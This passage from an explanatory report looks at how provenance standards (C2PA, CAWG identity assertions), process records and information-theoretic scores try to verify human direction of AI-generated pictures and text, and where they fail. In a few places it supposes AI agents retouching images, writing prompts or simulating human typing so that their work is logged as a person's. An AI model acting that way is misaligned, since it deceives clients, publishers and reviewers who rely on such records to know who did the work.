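The output also depends on the reference image. With version B's prompt but no sketch, the lighthouse could appear anywhere in the frame. Many tools have a setting for how closely the result should follow the reference, and changing it can turn a faithful rendering of the sketch into a loose variation.

Online services can also change a prompt's results in ways that users can't see. The company may replace the model but keep the product's name, which is why IPTC's separate version field is useful. It may also change how it rewrites prompts or add hidden instructions. If it stops offering the old model, the designer may be unable to run a saved prompt on it again.

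Two computers can produce slightly different pictures even with the same model, seed and settings. Graphics processors and software versions don't all round numbers in the same way, and small differences can grow over many steps. A picture is easiest to reproduce with an open model on the same computer, where the user controls all of these factors.

Failing to reproduce the lighthouse therefore doesn't prove that the saved prompt is false, and reproducing it wouldn't show that a person directed much of the image. The prompt "cartoon spaceship" with a fixed seed and settings may produce the same picture every time, although the person decided almost nothing about how the spaceship looks.

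### Prompts in separate parts

A saved prompt is usually one block of text, which makes it hard for software to check whether the result followed each instruction. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (Egami and Hamasaki, 2026) proposes dividing the prompt into five parts: the role given to the model, background information, requirements, examples and the output format. The metadata also includes the model, its settings, a confidence score and the prompt's author. The creator, rather than the software maker, then signs the content and metadata with a personal key.

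For the lighthouse, a program could list "seen from the beach", "flat colours" and "no people" as separate requirements and check each against the picture. This would show more clearly how closely the picture followed the instructions, but not which unrequested details the designer deliberately kept.

The researchers tested the idea only on text, and for a different purpose, which was to help other AI systems select reliable AI-generated material for training. They used GPT-5-mini to divide 1,150 prompts from an existing benchmark into parts, and had three language models answer prompts from the training portion. They then trained one much smaller model on the answer to each prompt that best followed the instructions, and a second small model on answers picked at random.

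On new prompts, the model trained on selected answers met 47.3% of the individual requirements, compared with 45.5% for the model trained on random answers. It met every requirement in 16.1% of prompts, compared with 15.8%. These gains are small, and another AI model judged the answers, but its judgments weren't checked against human ones. The experiment suggests that divided prompts can help software sort AI-generated text, but it didn't test whether they help people understand what a human contributed.

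Using GPT-5-mini to divide the prompts may also make a designer seem to have planned more than she did, if it turns an untidy paragraph into a neat list of requirements. A careful record would keep her original wording next to the edited version.

Egami and Hamasaki acknowledge that publishers have little reason to adopt their system, because most of the benefits go to people who reuse the content. The designer of version B has a stronger motive, since detailed metadata could show work that an AI label hides, but the designer of version A has almost none, because the same metadata would reveal that she wrote one sentence.

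## Can a claim of human direction be verified?

The designer of version B benefits from a detailed record only if other people believe it. Software can check whether anyone has altered the record and whose program signed it, but not whether she drew the sketch or thought of the prompts herself. Testing those claims requires evidence of how she worked, such as drafts and working files, and a determined person can fake most of that.

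### What a signature proves

C2PA defines three results for a manifest that passes its checks, each stricter than the one before:

- **Well-formed.** The manifest follows the rules of the format.
- **Valid.** Nobody has changed the manifest since the program signed it. The signer's certificate, a digital document that links a signing key to its owner, was in date and had no known revocation.
- **Trusted.** The certificate also traces back to an authority on a list that the checking software accepts.

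None of these results means that the statements in the manifest are true. C2PA (2025) says that Content Credentials offer no "value judgments" about the truth of provenance data. The word "trusted" is easy to misread because the coalition's trust model covers only the signer's identity, and readers must decide for themselves whether to believe the rest.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a manifest can pass validation and still contain "arbitrary attestations" that someone added when first signing the file or when signing it again. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which an attacker removes the manifest and attaches one with altered assertions. The new signature is genuine, so to detect the change, a reader would have to notice that it came from a different signer.

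Even the promise to detect tampering has gaps. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and tested software that implements it. They found several ways in which a check can mislead:

- Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but Adobe's checking tool went on reporting the signature as valid. Another tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
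- The researchers replaced the time-stamp on a signed picture, and checking software displayed the new date without a warning.
- They changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the camera leaves that part of the file out of the hash.
- An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file was the same.

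Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. C2PA runs a conformance programme, in which companies sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products meet its requirements. The researchers object that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examines the source code. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

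The time-stamp problem matters for verifying human direction because dates could show that the designer's sketch existed before the generated picture. But someone who wants to exaggerate her part in a poster can give a false statement to a program that works correctly, without attacking the cryptography.

### Observed and declared claims

A manifest shows that the signer stands behind the "created" assertions but not the "gathered" ones. The signature makes later changes to either group detectable, whether the assertion is a false note about a hand-drawn sketch or an accurate log of a crop.

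Under C2PA's specification, for example, the signer isn't responsible for the accuracy of a location in a photograph's ordinary metadata, even when the hash covers it. If the camera copies the same coordinates into a created assertion, the signer vouches for them.

For version B, the line between what software can observe and what someone has to declare would run roughly like this:

| Part of the work | What software could observe | What someone would have to declare |
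|---|---|---|
| Sketch | The upload of a file, and when | Who drew it |
| Prompts | The words and the time of each request | Who wrote the words |
| Selection | Which picture she saved | Why she preferred it |
| Retouching | Brush strokes and their positions | Who moved the brush |

The last row is the most awkward for the standard because AI agents can now operate ordinary computer programs, moving the cursor and choosing tools as a person would. If an agent retouched the lighthouse this way, the editor might log `c2pa.drawing` with the code `humanEdits`, because nobody used a generative tool inside the editor. The log would correctly record the brush strokes but wrongly attribute them to a person. So an observed claim is strong evidence of what a program did, but much weaker evidence that a person was operating it.

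A reader may still not see the difference between the two kinds of claim. *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out that even accurate provenance can mislead, depending on how software displays it. If a viewing program listed the designer's own statement and the logged brush strokes under one tick mark, both would look equally authoritative.

### Tying a named person to a role

Because C2PA signatures identify software and devices, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to name a person to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines a statement that a person signs with her own credential. For version B, it would work as follows:

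1. The image editor prepares its assertions, including the list of actions and the hash of the picture.
2. It presents the designer with a list of the assertions that she is to endorse, with a hash of each.
3. She signs the list with her credential and can add a role.
4. The editor checks her signature, puts the signed list into the manifest and then signs the whole manifest itself.

A simplified result might look like this:

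```
Manifest 2: image editor
  c2pa.actions     opened; drawing (humanEdits)
  cawg.identity    signed by: the designer
                   role: cawg.creator
                   covers: c2pa.actions, hash of the picture
  Signature        maker of the image editor
```

The manifest now has signatures from two parties. The designer's list must include the hash of the picture, so nobody can move her endorsement to another poster. She can endorse some assertions and leave out others. In one of the Creator Assertions Working Group's examples, a photojournalist signs for her photograph and her edits, and her photo editor signs for his own edits. An organisation can also sign to endorse an individual's signature.

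The standard roles are main creator, secondary creator, editor, producer, publisher, sponsor and translator. None describes someone who wrote prompts or directed a model's work. The designer could invent a role, though other software might not recognise it, or she could choose "creator", which seems hard to reconcile with IPTC's rule that nobody should treat the writer of a prompt as the image's creator.

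The signer's role is also self-reported. Yakoa (2025), in a proposal to extend the standard, objected that creators certify their own roles and that the resulting statement "merits limited trust". The working group takes the signature to mean that the person authorised the work or took an active part in it. An art director who approved the poster after a glance could therefore sign it, and so could the designer who retouched it. The signature doesn't convey ownership, and the "named actor" may be an organisation or software.

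How much the name can be trusted depends on who confirmed it. The designer can use a certificate or an identity claims aggregator, which collects evidence of who she is and vouches for it to others. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, this evidence can include verified websites, social media accounts, official identity documents and professional accreditations. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* presents the aggregator as a new part of version 1.1.

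But anyone can create an identifier and issue credentials under it. A valid signature therefore shows only who controls the identifier, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains, and the initiative's software trusts only issuers on an explicit list.

An identity assertion attaches the designer's name to her claim but doesn't make the claim true. If she signs a statement that she drew the sketch and a client later finds the original elsewhere, she can't easily deny having made the statement. This gives a professional with a reputation a reason to be accurate, but it does little to restrain someone who can abandon one account and open another.

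### Reasons to misstate

Overstating human direction can bring credit, commissions and, where the law protects only human authorship, copyright. It can also affect pay. Condrey (2026) notes in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* that AI-generated material can't count as "literary material" under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios. A screenwriter who began with a chatbot's draft therefore has a reason to say she wrote it herself.

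Other people want to avoid the stigma of an AI label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels, and suggests that this could discourage disclosure. Falsely claiming to have painted a picture oneself serves both motives. Someone who made an offensive picture might instead exaggerate the model's role to shift the blame.

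Many existing schemes rely on people's word. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" certification for books depends on a statement by the author. Amazon requires Kindle publishers to disclose AI-generated content but, by Condrey's account, has no way to check. These weaknesses are real, though Condrey has an interest in pointing them out because he works for WritersLogic and is proposing an alternative.

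Overclaiming human direction can also be harder than hiding the use of AI. The designer of version A would have to invent a sketch, a set of prompts and some retouching to overclaim convincingly, but she might be able to hide her use of AI just by taking a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the record. A missing record is still weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest people often lose theirs too.

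### How records disappear and how software can find them again

Social media platforms usually make a new copy of an uploaded picture at a different size or quality. C2PA acknowledges that platforms whose software doesn't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the manifest when they do this. Even if the manifest survived, its hash wouldn't match the new copy.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues measured the losses. They used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and found machine-readable signs of AI in 15 of them. They then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts and checked for labels 24 hours later.

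The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, and the researchers list C2PA data among the signals in OpenAI's output, but TikTok labelled neither of the two OpenAI files. The test was small, and the platforms change their systems often, so the ranking may not last.

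The researchers also downloaded the posts and checked them again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read. TikTok consistently added signals about its own AI labels to the downloaded files, and YouTube did so for some.

This pattern is especially bad for records of human direction. The signals that survived can help establish that a model made the picture, but the parts of the record that would credit the designer, such as the ingredient list with her sketch and the actions list with her retouching, are stored in the metadata that platforms tend to remove. After one upload, version B could look the same as version A to any software that checks it.

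C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", which identifies a picture by its content instead of its exact data. It has two forms:

- **Watermark.** The program hides an identifier in the picture. If the manifest goes missing, other software reads the identifier and uses it to look up a stored copy of the manifest.
- **Fingerprint.** Software calculates a short description from the picture itself and searches for stored manifests with a similar one. Nobody has to change the picture beforehand.

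*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* explains that a watermark may survive long enough to reconnect a picture to a much fuller record stored elsewhere. In principle, a viewer could use the watermark in a resized copy of version B to find the sketch, the prompts and the list of edits.

A manifest can be recovered only if a copy of it was stored. C2PA doesn't run or require a central store, and each operator sets its own rules about privacy and what it keeps. A recovered manifest also doesn't prove that the viewer's copy of the media is unaltered, because the manifest's hash matches only the original file. If someone had since changed the door in a picture of a lighthouse, for example, the viewer would have to compare the two pictures by eye to notice.

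Fingerprints match near-duplicates, so a search can return the wrong record. A search for the finished version B might return the manifest for the picture before retouching, which would give the designer too little credit. C2PA recommends that a person review any record that software finds this way. An attacker can also exploit near-duplicate matching by crafting a picture that matches someone else's record and so inherits its history, according to security research that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites.

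Having two sources of information also helps catch false statements. If a signed history describes an image as an ordinary photograph but the pixels contain an AI generator's watermark, a reviewer has reason to investigate. This check works better against people who hide AI use than against people who exaggerate their own role, because a watermark doesn't show how much thought someone put into a picture.

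### Evidence from the process

A process record can support claims that a signature can't. An artist's working file may keep a rough drawing, colours and corrections on separate layers. In version B, the designer could hide her retouching layer to show exactly what she changed in the generated picture. However, a layered file shows the final state of the work without establishing the order in which it was made. A person, or an agent with access to an image editor, could cut a finished AI picture into layers and trace it to add a "first sketch" underneath.

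A time-lapse shows the order in which a picture was made. Some drawing programs record the canvas automatically, so a viewer can watch shapes appear, move and disappear. False starts are especially informative, because a person who is working out a composition tends to make them. But the artist may be copying an AI image from a second screen. The recording and brushwork would then be genuine, but the composition would be the model's. A recording of the whole desktop would show more, but not an image on a phone beside the computer. Video models can also generate a plausible painting session from a finished picture.

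Prompt logs come closest to recording direction, because they contain what the person asked for. The wording can show whether forty prompts were corrections or just retries. The designer can easily rewrite a log exported as a text file, so a copy held by the AI company is stronger evidence. Neither copy shows who wrote the prompts. An AI agent could write forty careful corrections in a few minutes, and they would appear in the log as the account owner's.

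For text, the equivalent is a keystroke history or a writing replay, which shows a document changing as its author types, deletes and pastes. GPTZero, which sells AI detection, has a browser extension that records a replay in Google Docs and analyses typing patterns. Condrey objects that the analysis is proprietary, so nobody else can reproduce it.

A replay of the writing session easily exposes a whole chapter pasted in at once. It is much less useful if the writer reads an AI draft from another screen and types it out. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports that people who retyped AI-generated essays passed a timing check in all 34 recorded sessions. They passed because the check looked for human typing, which retyping also produces.

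*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes looking for signs of composition instead. When people compose, they plan, write and review in cycles, so the gap before one keystroke slightly predicts the gap before the next. In data from 300 writers, the correlation between neighbouring gaps was 0.111, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Timings drawn independently at random give about 0.

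That difference is real but small, and random timings are not the same as those of a person copying a text. An attacker could also deliberately simulate the pattern, as the proposal acknowledges. An AI agent could do this by pausing before difficult sentences and going back to correct mistakes as it types.

| Process record | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Layered file | Separate elements and corrections | Someone splits up a finished AI image |
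| Time-lapse | The order in which the work appeared | The artist copies an AI image, or a model generates the video |
| Prompt log | Requests and changes of mind | An agent writes the prompts |
| Writing replay | Typing, deletions and pastes | Someone retypes AI text, or an agent imitates composition |

Several records from different sources are harder to fake than one. Suppose the designer emails her sketch to the client on Monday, the AI company logs her prompts on Tuesday and the image editor signs the retouched file on Wednesday. She would need help from the client and the companies to invent that history afterwards, or she would have to plan the deception before anyone had questioned her and stage it as she went along. With C2PA's trusted time-stamps, an outside authority confirms that a signature existed by a certain date. This also makes a history harder to fake, provided that developers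 fix the weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found.

### A draft standard for signed process evidence

In February, Condrey (2026) proposed a common format for evidence about writing in *Proof of Process*, then revised the idea in March in *Cryptographic Proof of Process*. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The March version was not an adopted standard but an individual submission with "experimental" as its intended status and an expiry date of 26 September 2026.

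Under the February draft, a program on the author's computer takes a series of checkpoints as the text develops. Each checkpoint contains a hash of the current text, counts of the characters added and deleted, and information about typing rhythm, but none of the words. It also contains the hash of the checkpoint before it:

```
hash(n) = H( text hash, edit counts, timing data,
             delay proof, hash(n-1) )
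```

Here H is a standard hash function. If the author later rewrites an early checkpoint, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the next one. The "delay proof" is the result of a calculation that has to run one step after another, so adding processors doesn't shorten it. It sets a minimum time between checkpoints, which prevents someone from faking a month of work in an afternoon.

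The author sends the finished evidence to a separate program, which checks it and issues a signed report. A publisher can rely on the report or ask for the evidence.

Condrey divides the resulting claims into two groups. Anyone can verify "chain-verifiable" claims from the evidence alone, such as the order of the checkpoints and the minimum time between them. "Monitoring-dependent" claims, such as where the input came from, require trust in the recording program. The facts that matter most for human direction fall into the second group. A chain of checkpoints can establish that a document grew over six hours, but it can't establish that the author spent that time thinking.

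In the March draft, Condrey treats a work's author as the main adversary, because the author controls the machine and gains from a favourable result. Most systems that certify a computer's state assume an outside attacker instead. Special security hardware helps only if the author can't tamper with it.

The aim is to make forgery difficult, not impossible. That may be enough for a student essay, where cheating is only worthwhile if it's quicker than writing. It is less reassuring if an agent can cheaply type all night unattended. The February draft also excludes judgments about the author's identity or intentions, and about whether the text came from AI. Neither draft covers pictures, so the lighthouse designer would need something else.

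### Three disputes

In December 2022, a moderator of r/Art, a large forum on Reddit, banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a digital painting called *A Muse in Warzone*. The forum didn't allow AI art, and the moderator thought the painting looked AI-generated. Moran denied using AI and offered to share the working process or the layered file.

The moderator refused to believe the denial and added that the style looked so much like AI that it wouldn't matter if Moran had painted it. They decided the ban on the look of the finished picture, without using the evidence that had been offered and could have tested the accusation. Better records would not have helped, because the moderator was now objecting to how the painting looked, regardless of who had made it.

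In the summer of 2025, a band called The Velvet Sundown quickly gained a large audience on Spotify, but listeners and journalists could find no concerts, interviews or trace of its supposed members. The streaming service Deezer flagged its music as AI-generated. A man who called himself Andrew Frelon told reporters he spoke for the band, then admitted he had no connection with it.

In July, the band's own Spotify profile began to describe it as "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction". That admission settled the question of AI use and agreed with Deezer's finding. The human creative direction, however, was only declared, with no evidence behind it. Nobody outside the project could tell whether "direction" meant months of rewriting or a handful of prompts. An identity assertion would at least have made Frelon's hoax harder, since he couldn't have signed with the band's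 credential.

The dispute over *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, was about who had used AI. Ballard self-published the book before the publisher Hachette took it on. Readers suspected from the prose that AI had written parts of it. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the planned US edition and withdrew the British one. Ballard denied using AI to write the novel and said an acquaintance who had worked on the self-published version had used it.

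Hachette's decision about whether to sell the book did not publicly establish who had written which passages. The finished text couldn't show whether the author or an editor had used a chatbot. Comparing dated drafts from before and after the acquaintance's edit could have tested Ballard's account by showing which passages had changed.

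## Can human direction be measured as a number?

A process record can contain hundreds of prompts, drafts and rejected pictures, so a competition judge or platform comparing many works might prefer a single number. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, based on information theory, that estimates what share of the information in an AI-generated text came from the person's input. The result depends heavily on which AI model does the calculation and which inputs the record includes.

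### How the measure works

In information theory, an unlikely event carries more information than a likely one. The self-information of an event, also called its surprisal, is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin landing heads has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit. Rolling a five on a fair eight-sided die has a probability of 1/8 and carries 3 bits. When independent events happen together, their probabilities multiply, so their bits add.

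A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the model's probability of producing the whole text. Xie and colleagues calculate this probability twice for the same text *y*, once without the person's input *x* and once with it:

```
I(y)   = -log2 p(y)         information in the text without the input
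I(y|x) = -log2 p(y|x)       information that remains given the input
```

The difference is the information that the input and the text share, called their mutual information. The contribution score, φ (phi), divides it by the total:

```
I(x,y) = I(y) - I(y|x) = log2 [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

φ = I(x,y) / I(y) = 1 - I(y|x) / I(y)
```

Suppose a short story carries 800 bits of information without the prompt and 600 bits given the prompt. The prompt accounts for 200 bits, so φ = 200/800 = 0.25. The prompt made that exact story 2²⁰⁰ times more likely. The other 600 bits reflect choices of wording and content that the prompt left open.

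A score near 1 means the input almost fully determined the text, as when someone asks a chatbot to repeat a passage word for word. A score of 0 means the input made no difference to the text's probability. Textbooks usually use "mutual information" for an average over many pairs of inputs and outputs, and that average can't be negative. But the value for a single pair can be negative if the input makes the output less likely, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*. If someone asked for a story about a lighthouse and the model wrote about a windmill, φ could be below zero.

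### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues took 2,000 examples each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and academic abstracts. They gave language models decreasing amounts of each original: the full text with a request to polish it, a summary, the title, or (except for poems) a subject of two to four words. They calculated the scores with two open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral.

The average score fell at each step, as the researchers expected. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the test on 30 of the news items with a version of Llama-3 and found the same order:

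| What the model received | Average φ |
|---|---|
| Full draft to polish | 0.846 |
| Summary | 0.708 |
| Title | 0.536 |
| Subject | 0.488 |

The order is sensible, but the lower scores look far too high. Someone who typed a few words naming a subject would get credit for almost half the information in a news article. This is probably because the calculation starts from a model with no input, which could produce any kind of text, so even the most basic request makes the article much more predictable.

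Xie and colleagues also asked three annotators to compare 1,500 pairs of examples and say which had the higher human contribution. The majority's choice matched the ranking by φ in 95.93% of pairs. This is weaker support for φ than the figure suggests, because the study included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the share of information that came from the human input. The agreement therefore shows that φ fits this definition, but the annotators couldn't apply their own criteria, such as giving a clever title more credit than a dull summary.

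Several other tests changed one condition at a time:

- **Style.** Asking for informal, formal, storytelling or news-report prose had little effect on the scores.
- **Length.** When the same title produced a longer article, φ fell because the person's input made up a smaller share.
- **Randomness.** Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices less predictable, generally lowered φ.
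- **Manipulation.** Telling the model to use rare words or imitate human writing barely changed the scores.
- **Real conversations.** In a sample of 2,500 ChatGPT requests, editing and rewriting generally scored higher than creative writing. One editing example scored 92.86%, and one creative example 16.14%.

The temperature result shows that a person's share of the information is different from the work they did. Two people could type the same prompt and get different scores because one of them had changed the temperature setting.

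### Which model does the calculation

I(y) has no single correct value, because each model gives the same text a different probability. A model trained on few sea stories would give a story full of nautical terms a lower probability than a model trained on many. Amin and colleagues warn that scores from different families of models are not on a common scale, so 0.6 from one model may not be equivalent to 0.6 from another.

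Many commercial services also don't release the probabilities that the calculation needs. Xie and colleagues therefore tested whether Llama-3 and Mixtral could stand in for other models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results still followed the expected order from polishing to subject. That would be enough to compare large groups of texts, but a dispute over one novel would depend on the exact figure, which could change with the choice of substitute model.

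For texts without a known prompt, Xie and colleagues estimate the least a person must have supplied. They assume that a suitable prompt would lower the text's average surprisal per token to a fixed threshold, and they attribute the surprisal above that threshold to the person. This estimate matched the annotators in 92.87% of pairs. But because it uses only the finished text, unusual wording raises it, whoever supplied that wording.

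### Copied codes and pasted prompts

Amin and colleagues found an easy way to inflate the score. They added eight random details, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11", to a request for a news article and told the model to include them. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but easy to predict with it, so it counts as a large human contribution. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score for articles written from a title rose from 0.55 to 0.75, above the score for articles written from a summary.

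The reason is that φ is a weighted average over the parts of a text, and the weights depend on how surprising each part is. Suppose the article itself holds 80% of the information and scores 0.40, while the codes hold 20% and score 0.95:

```
φ = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51
```

The codes raised the score by 0.11 without adding anything to the story, but they are conspicuous, and an editor would probably notice them. Requiring two words in the article is a less visible trick, and it raised the score by only about 0.03. Names, quotations and technical terms can have the same effect as the codes, so a filter that removed all such text would also discard real contributions.

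The score also depends on how much of the prompt is on record. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same padded articles averaged 0.85 when the calculation included the full prompt and 0.15 when it left out the codes. An AI company with complete logs and a teacher who saw only part of the prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

Text copied into a prompt also counts in full as human input. Someone could paste one chatbot's article into another, ask it to polish the text, and get roughly the same score as a person who wrote the draft themselves. The original experiments unintentionally show this, since GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that served as "human input".

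Amin and colleagues prove that a better model can't solve this problem. Suppose the same prompt and result could come from a person whose contribution was 0.8 or from one who pasted everything and whose contribution was 0. Any method that uses only the prompt and the result must give both people the same score, so it will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Drafts or authenticated logs could distinguish the two cases.

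Editing by hand causes the opposite problem. If the author of the 800-bit story adds a 100-bit sentence that the prompt doesn't help predict, the total becomes 900 bits without the prompt and 700 with it. Her own sentence lowers her score from 0.25 to 0.22. Adding the sentence to the recorded input would correct this, but only if someone knows which sentences are hers. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selection, editing and arrangement may be important creative contributions that their measure doesn't capture. The measure also doesn't rate creativity, as they note, so a dull ten-page brief can score higher than a brilliant five-word idea.

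### Measuring ideas instead of wording

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) compares a text with what a model would write if given only the task, such as a newspaper headline to write an article for. Someone who supplied only the headline should therefore score close to zero.

One method breaks an article into separate facts and has a model write a new article from them. It then removes facts, starting with the most surprising, until the rewritten article is no more surprising than one written from the headline alone. The score is the share of facts removed. In a test on 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for human-written articles and 0.0 for AI-generated ones.

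Because the method scores rewritten versions, the original phrasing matters less. Articles that a model had translated into German or Korean and back gave results close to those of the originals. This would help a writer who works out an argument in her own language and uses AI to put it into English.

However, the scores still partly reflect style. AI text that came from another model or had been run through a paraphrasing tool scored somewhat higher for originality than it should have. School essays scored lower than news, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the essays' use of widely known facts, so a thoughtful essay on a familiar subject could score low. The method also can't distinguish a surprising fact the author discovered from one copied from another newspaper.

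*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* measures human direction from the conversation instead of the finished text. Its software, CoTrace, breaks the user's goals into small requirements and traces who introduced or influenced each one. In 638 conversations with chatbots, the models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping overall. Their share was higher for individual requirements, at about 33% in writing tasks and 47% in data analysis. The human share therefore depends on whether one counts broad aims or details.

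### How many bits a choice adds

None of these methods counts the choice that the designer of version B made among the generated pictures. Information theory can include it. If a generator has a probability *p* of producing a particular picture, the chance that the picture is among four it makes is at most 4*p*. Her choice can therefore make the picture at most four times as likely to become the final poster, which adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

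The average is lower if she always picks the best picture by a fixed standard, because chance decides which four she sees. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied this kind of selection in language models. They proved that the average gain from picking the best of *n* outputs is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Converted to bits, the limits are:

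| Pictures to choose from | Most that one choice can add | Upper limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 40 | 5.3 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits |

Looking through ten times as many pictures before choosing one adds only about 3.3 bits to the maximum information in a person's choice. Choosing in rounds adds bits faster. If a person picks one of four pictures, asks for four variations of it and continues until they have made ten choices, those choices can total up to 20 bits.

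In the story example, picking the best of four drafts could add at most 2 bits to the 200 from the prompt, which would raise the score from 0.25 to at most 0.2525.

### Why 2 bits looks tiny next to a picture

An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 1.57 million bits, and two bits is about one part in 790,000 of that. On this calculation, even after a week of choosing among pictures, the designer's share would be too small to be worth printing on a label.

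But most of those bits describe details that nobody looking at the poster would think of as decisions. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) found that in diffusion models, which generate images starting from noise, much of the stored information goes into fine detail such as texture. The information linking an image to its label, such as "dog", was only about 0.01% to 0.1% of the total, even though the label determines what the picture shows.

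Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, reduced a picture of the same size to 16 bits. Their software rebuilt a natural-looking picture with recognisable content, although it no longer matched the original closely. This was possible because the model already contained a great deal of information about what pictures look like. A 2-bit choice is 12.5% of this 16-bit description and about 0.0001% of the other, so its share depends on how much detail the description has to preserve.

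This also makes φ hard to use for images. Xie and colleagues tested only text and expect other media to need changes to the method. The top half of the fraction can be estimated with a method from Kong and colleagues, who add noise to a picture and measure how much better a diffusion model predicts the noise when it has the prompt. Combining the improvement across different amounts of noise gives the information that the prompt and picture share. The method can also map which parts of a picture a given word helps to predict, so it might show that "dusk" mainly affected the sky.

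The denominator is the problem, because the total information in a picture depends on its resolution and on how precisely the file records each colour. Saving the lighthouse poster at a higher resolution could lower the designer's share without changing anything she decided.

Even with a better total, bits may be the wrong way to value a choice. Choosing whether the viewer sees the lighthouse from the beach or the sea could take only 1 bit, but it changes the whole composition. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that an artist has a stronger claim to authorship if she controls the standard for what counts as good, which outputs to keep and how they fit together. By that reasoning, applying a consistent standard across forty pictures matters more than the 5.3 bits needed to record which one she kept. Recording a random click would take the same 5.3 bits, so the number doesn't indicate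 whether she had a standard.

### Prompts, minutes, edits and pixels

Simpler measures are easier to understand but have similar weaknesses. A prompt count, such as the 624 that Jason Allen reported for his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, doesn't distinguish corrections from retries. Measuring time spent gives higher scores to people who work slowly or leave a program open while they're away.

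Researchers who study text often count edits or matching words. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses several measures of how heavily AI has edited a text, including Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to convert one text into another. Turning "safe" into "unsafe" takes only two such changes but reverses the meaning. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) estimates how much of a final text came from AI suggestions by matching sequences of words between the two. It also compares their meanings, which can catch passages the writer paraphrased.

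For pictures, the closest equivalent is the share of pixels that changed. Adjusting the brightness changes nearly every pixel, while removing a small boat changes very few and may matter much more to the picture.

The three lighthouse posters show how much the choice of measure matters. In this comparison, the designer of version C used a button to replace the sky and typed nothing. The figures are invented, and the last two rows show the order expected from φ rather than calculated scores.

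| Measure | Version A: one sentence | Version B: sketch, forty prompts, retouching | Version C: photograph with AI sky | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 | 40 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Minutes at the computer | 1 | 300 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Minutes including the trip to the lighthouse | 1 | 300 | 480 | C, B, A |
| Brush strokes by hand | 0 | 200 | 0 | B first, A and C tied |
| Pixels that no model generated | 0% | 5% | 45% | C, B, A |
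| φ, counting typed words only | Low | Higher | Zero | B, A, C |
| φ, counting all inputs | Low | Higher | Probably highest | C, B, A |

No measure ranks version A first, but most people could tell that without a number. The measures give conflicting results for versions B and C, where a dispute over credit is more likely. Some even rank version A above the photograph, because the designer typed a sentence to make version A and pressed a button to take the photograph.

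The last two rows use the same formula but produce different orders. In version C, the photograph largely determines the final picture, so leaving it out of the recorded input removes nearly everything the designer supplied. Amin and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such a score name the text, recorded input and model used to calculate it. For the posters, that would mean stating whether the calculation included the sketch and photograph as well as the prompts.

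## How do creators and audiences judge who contributed what?

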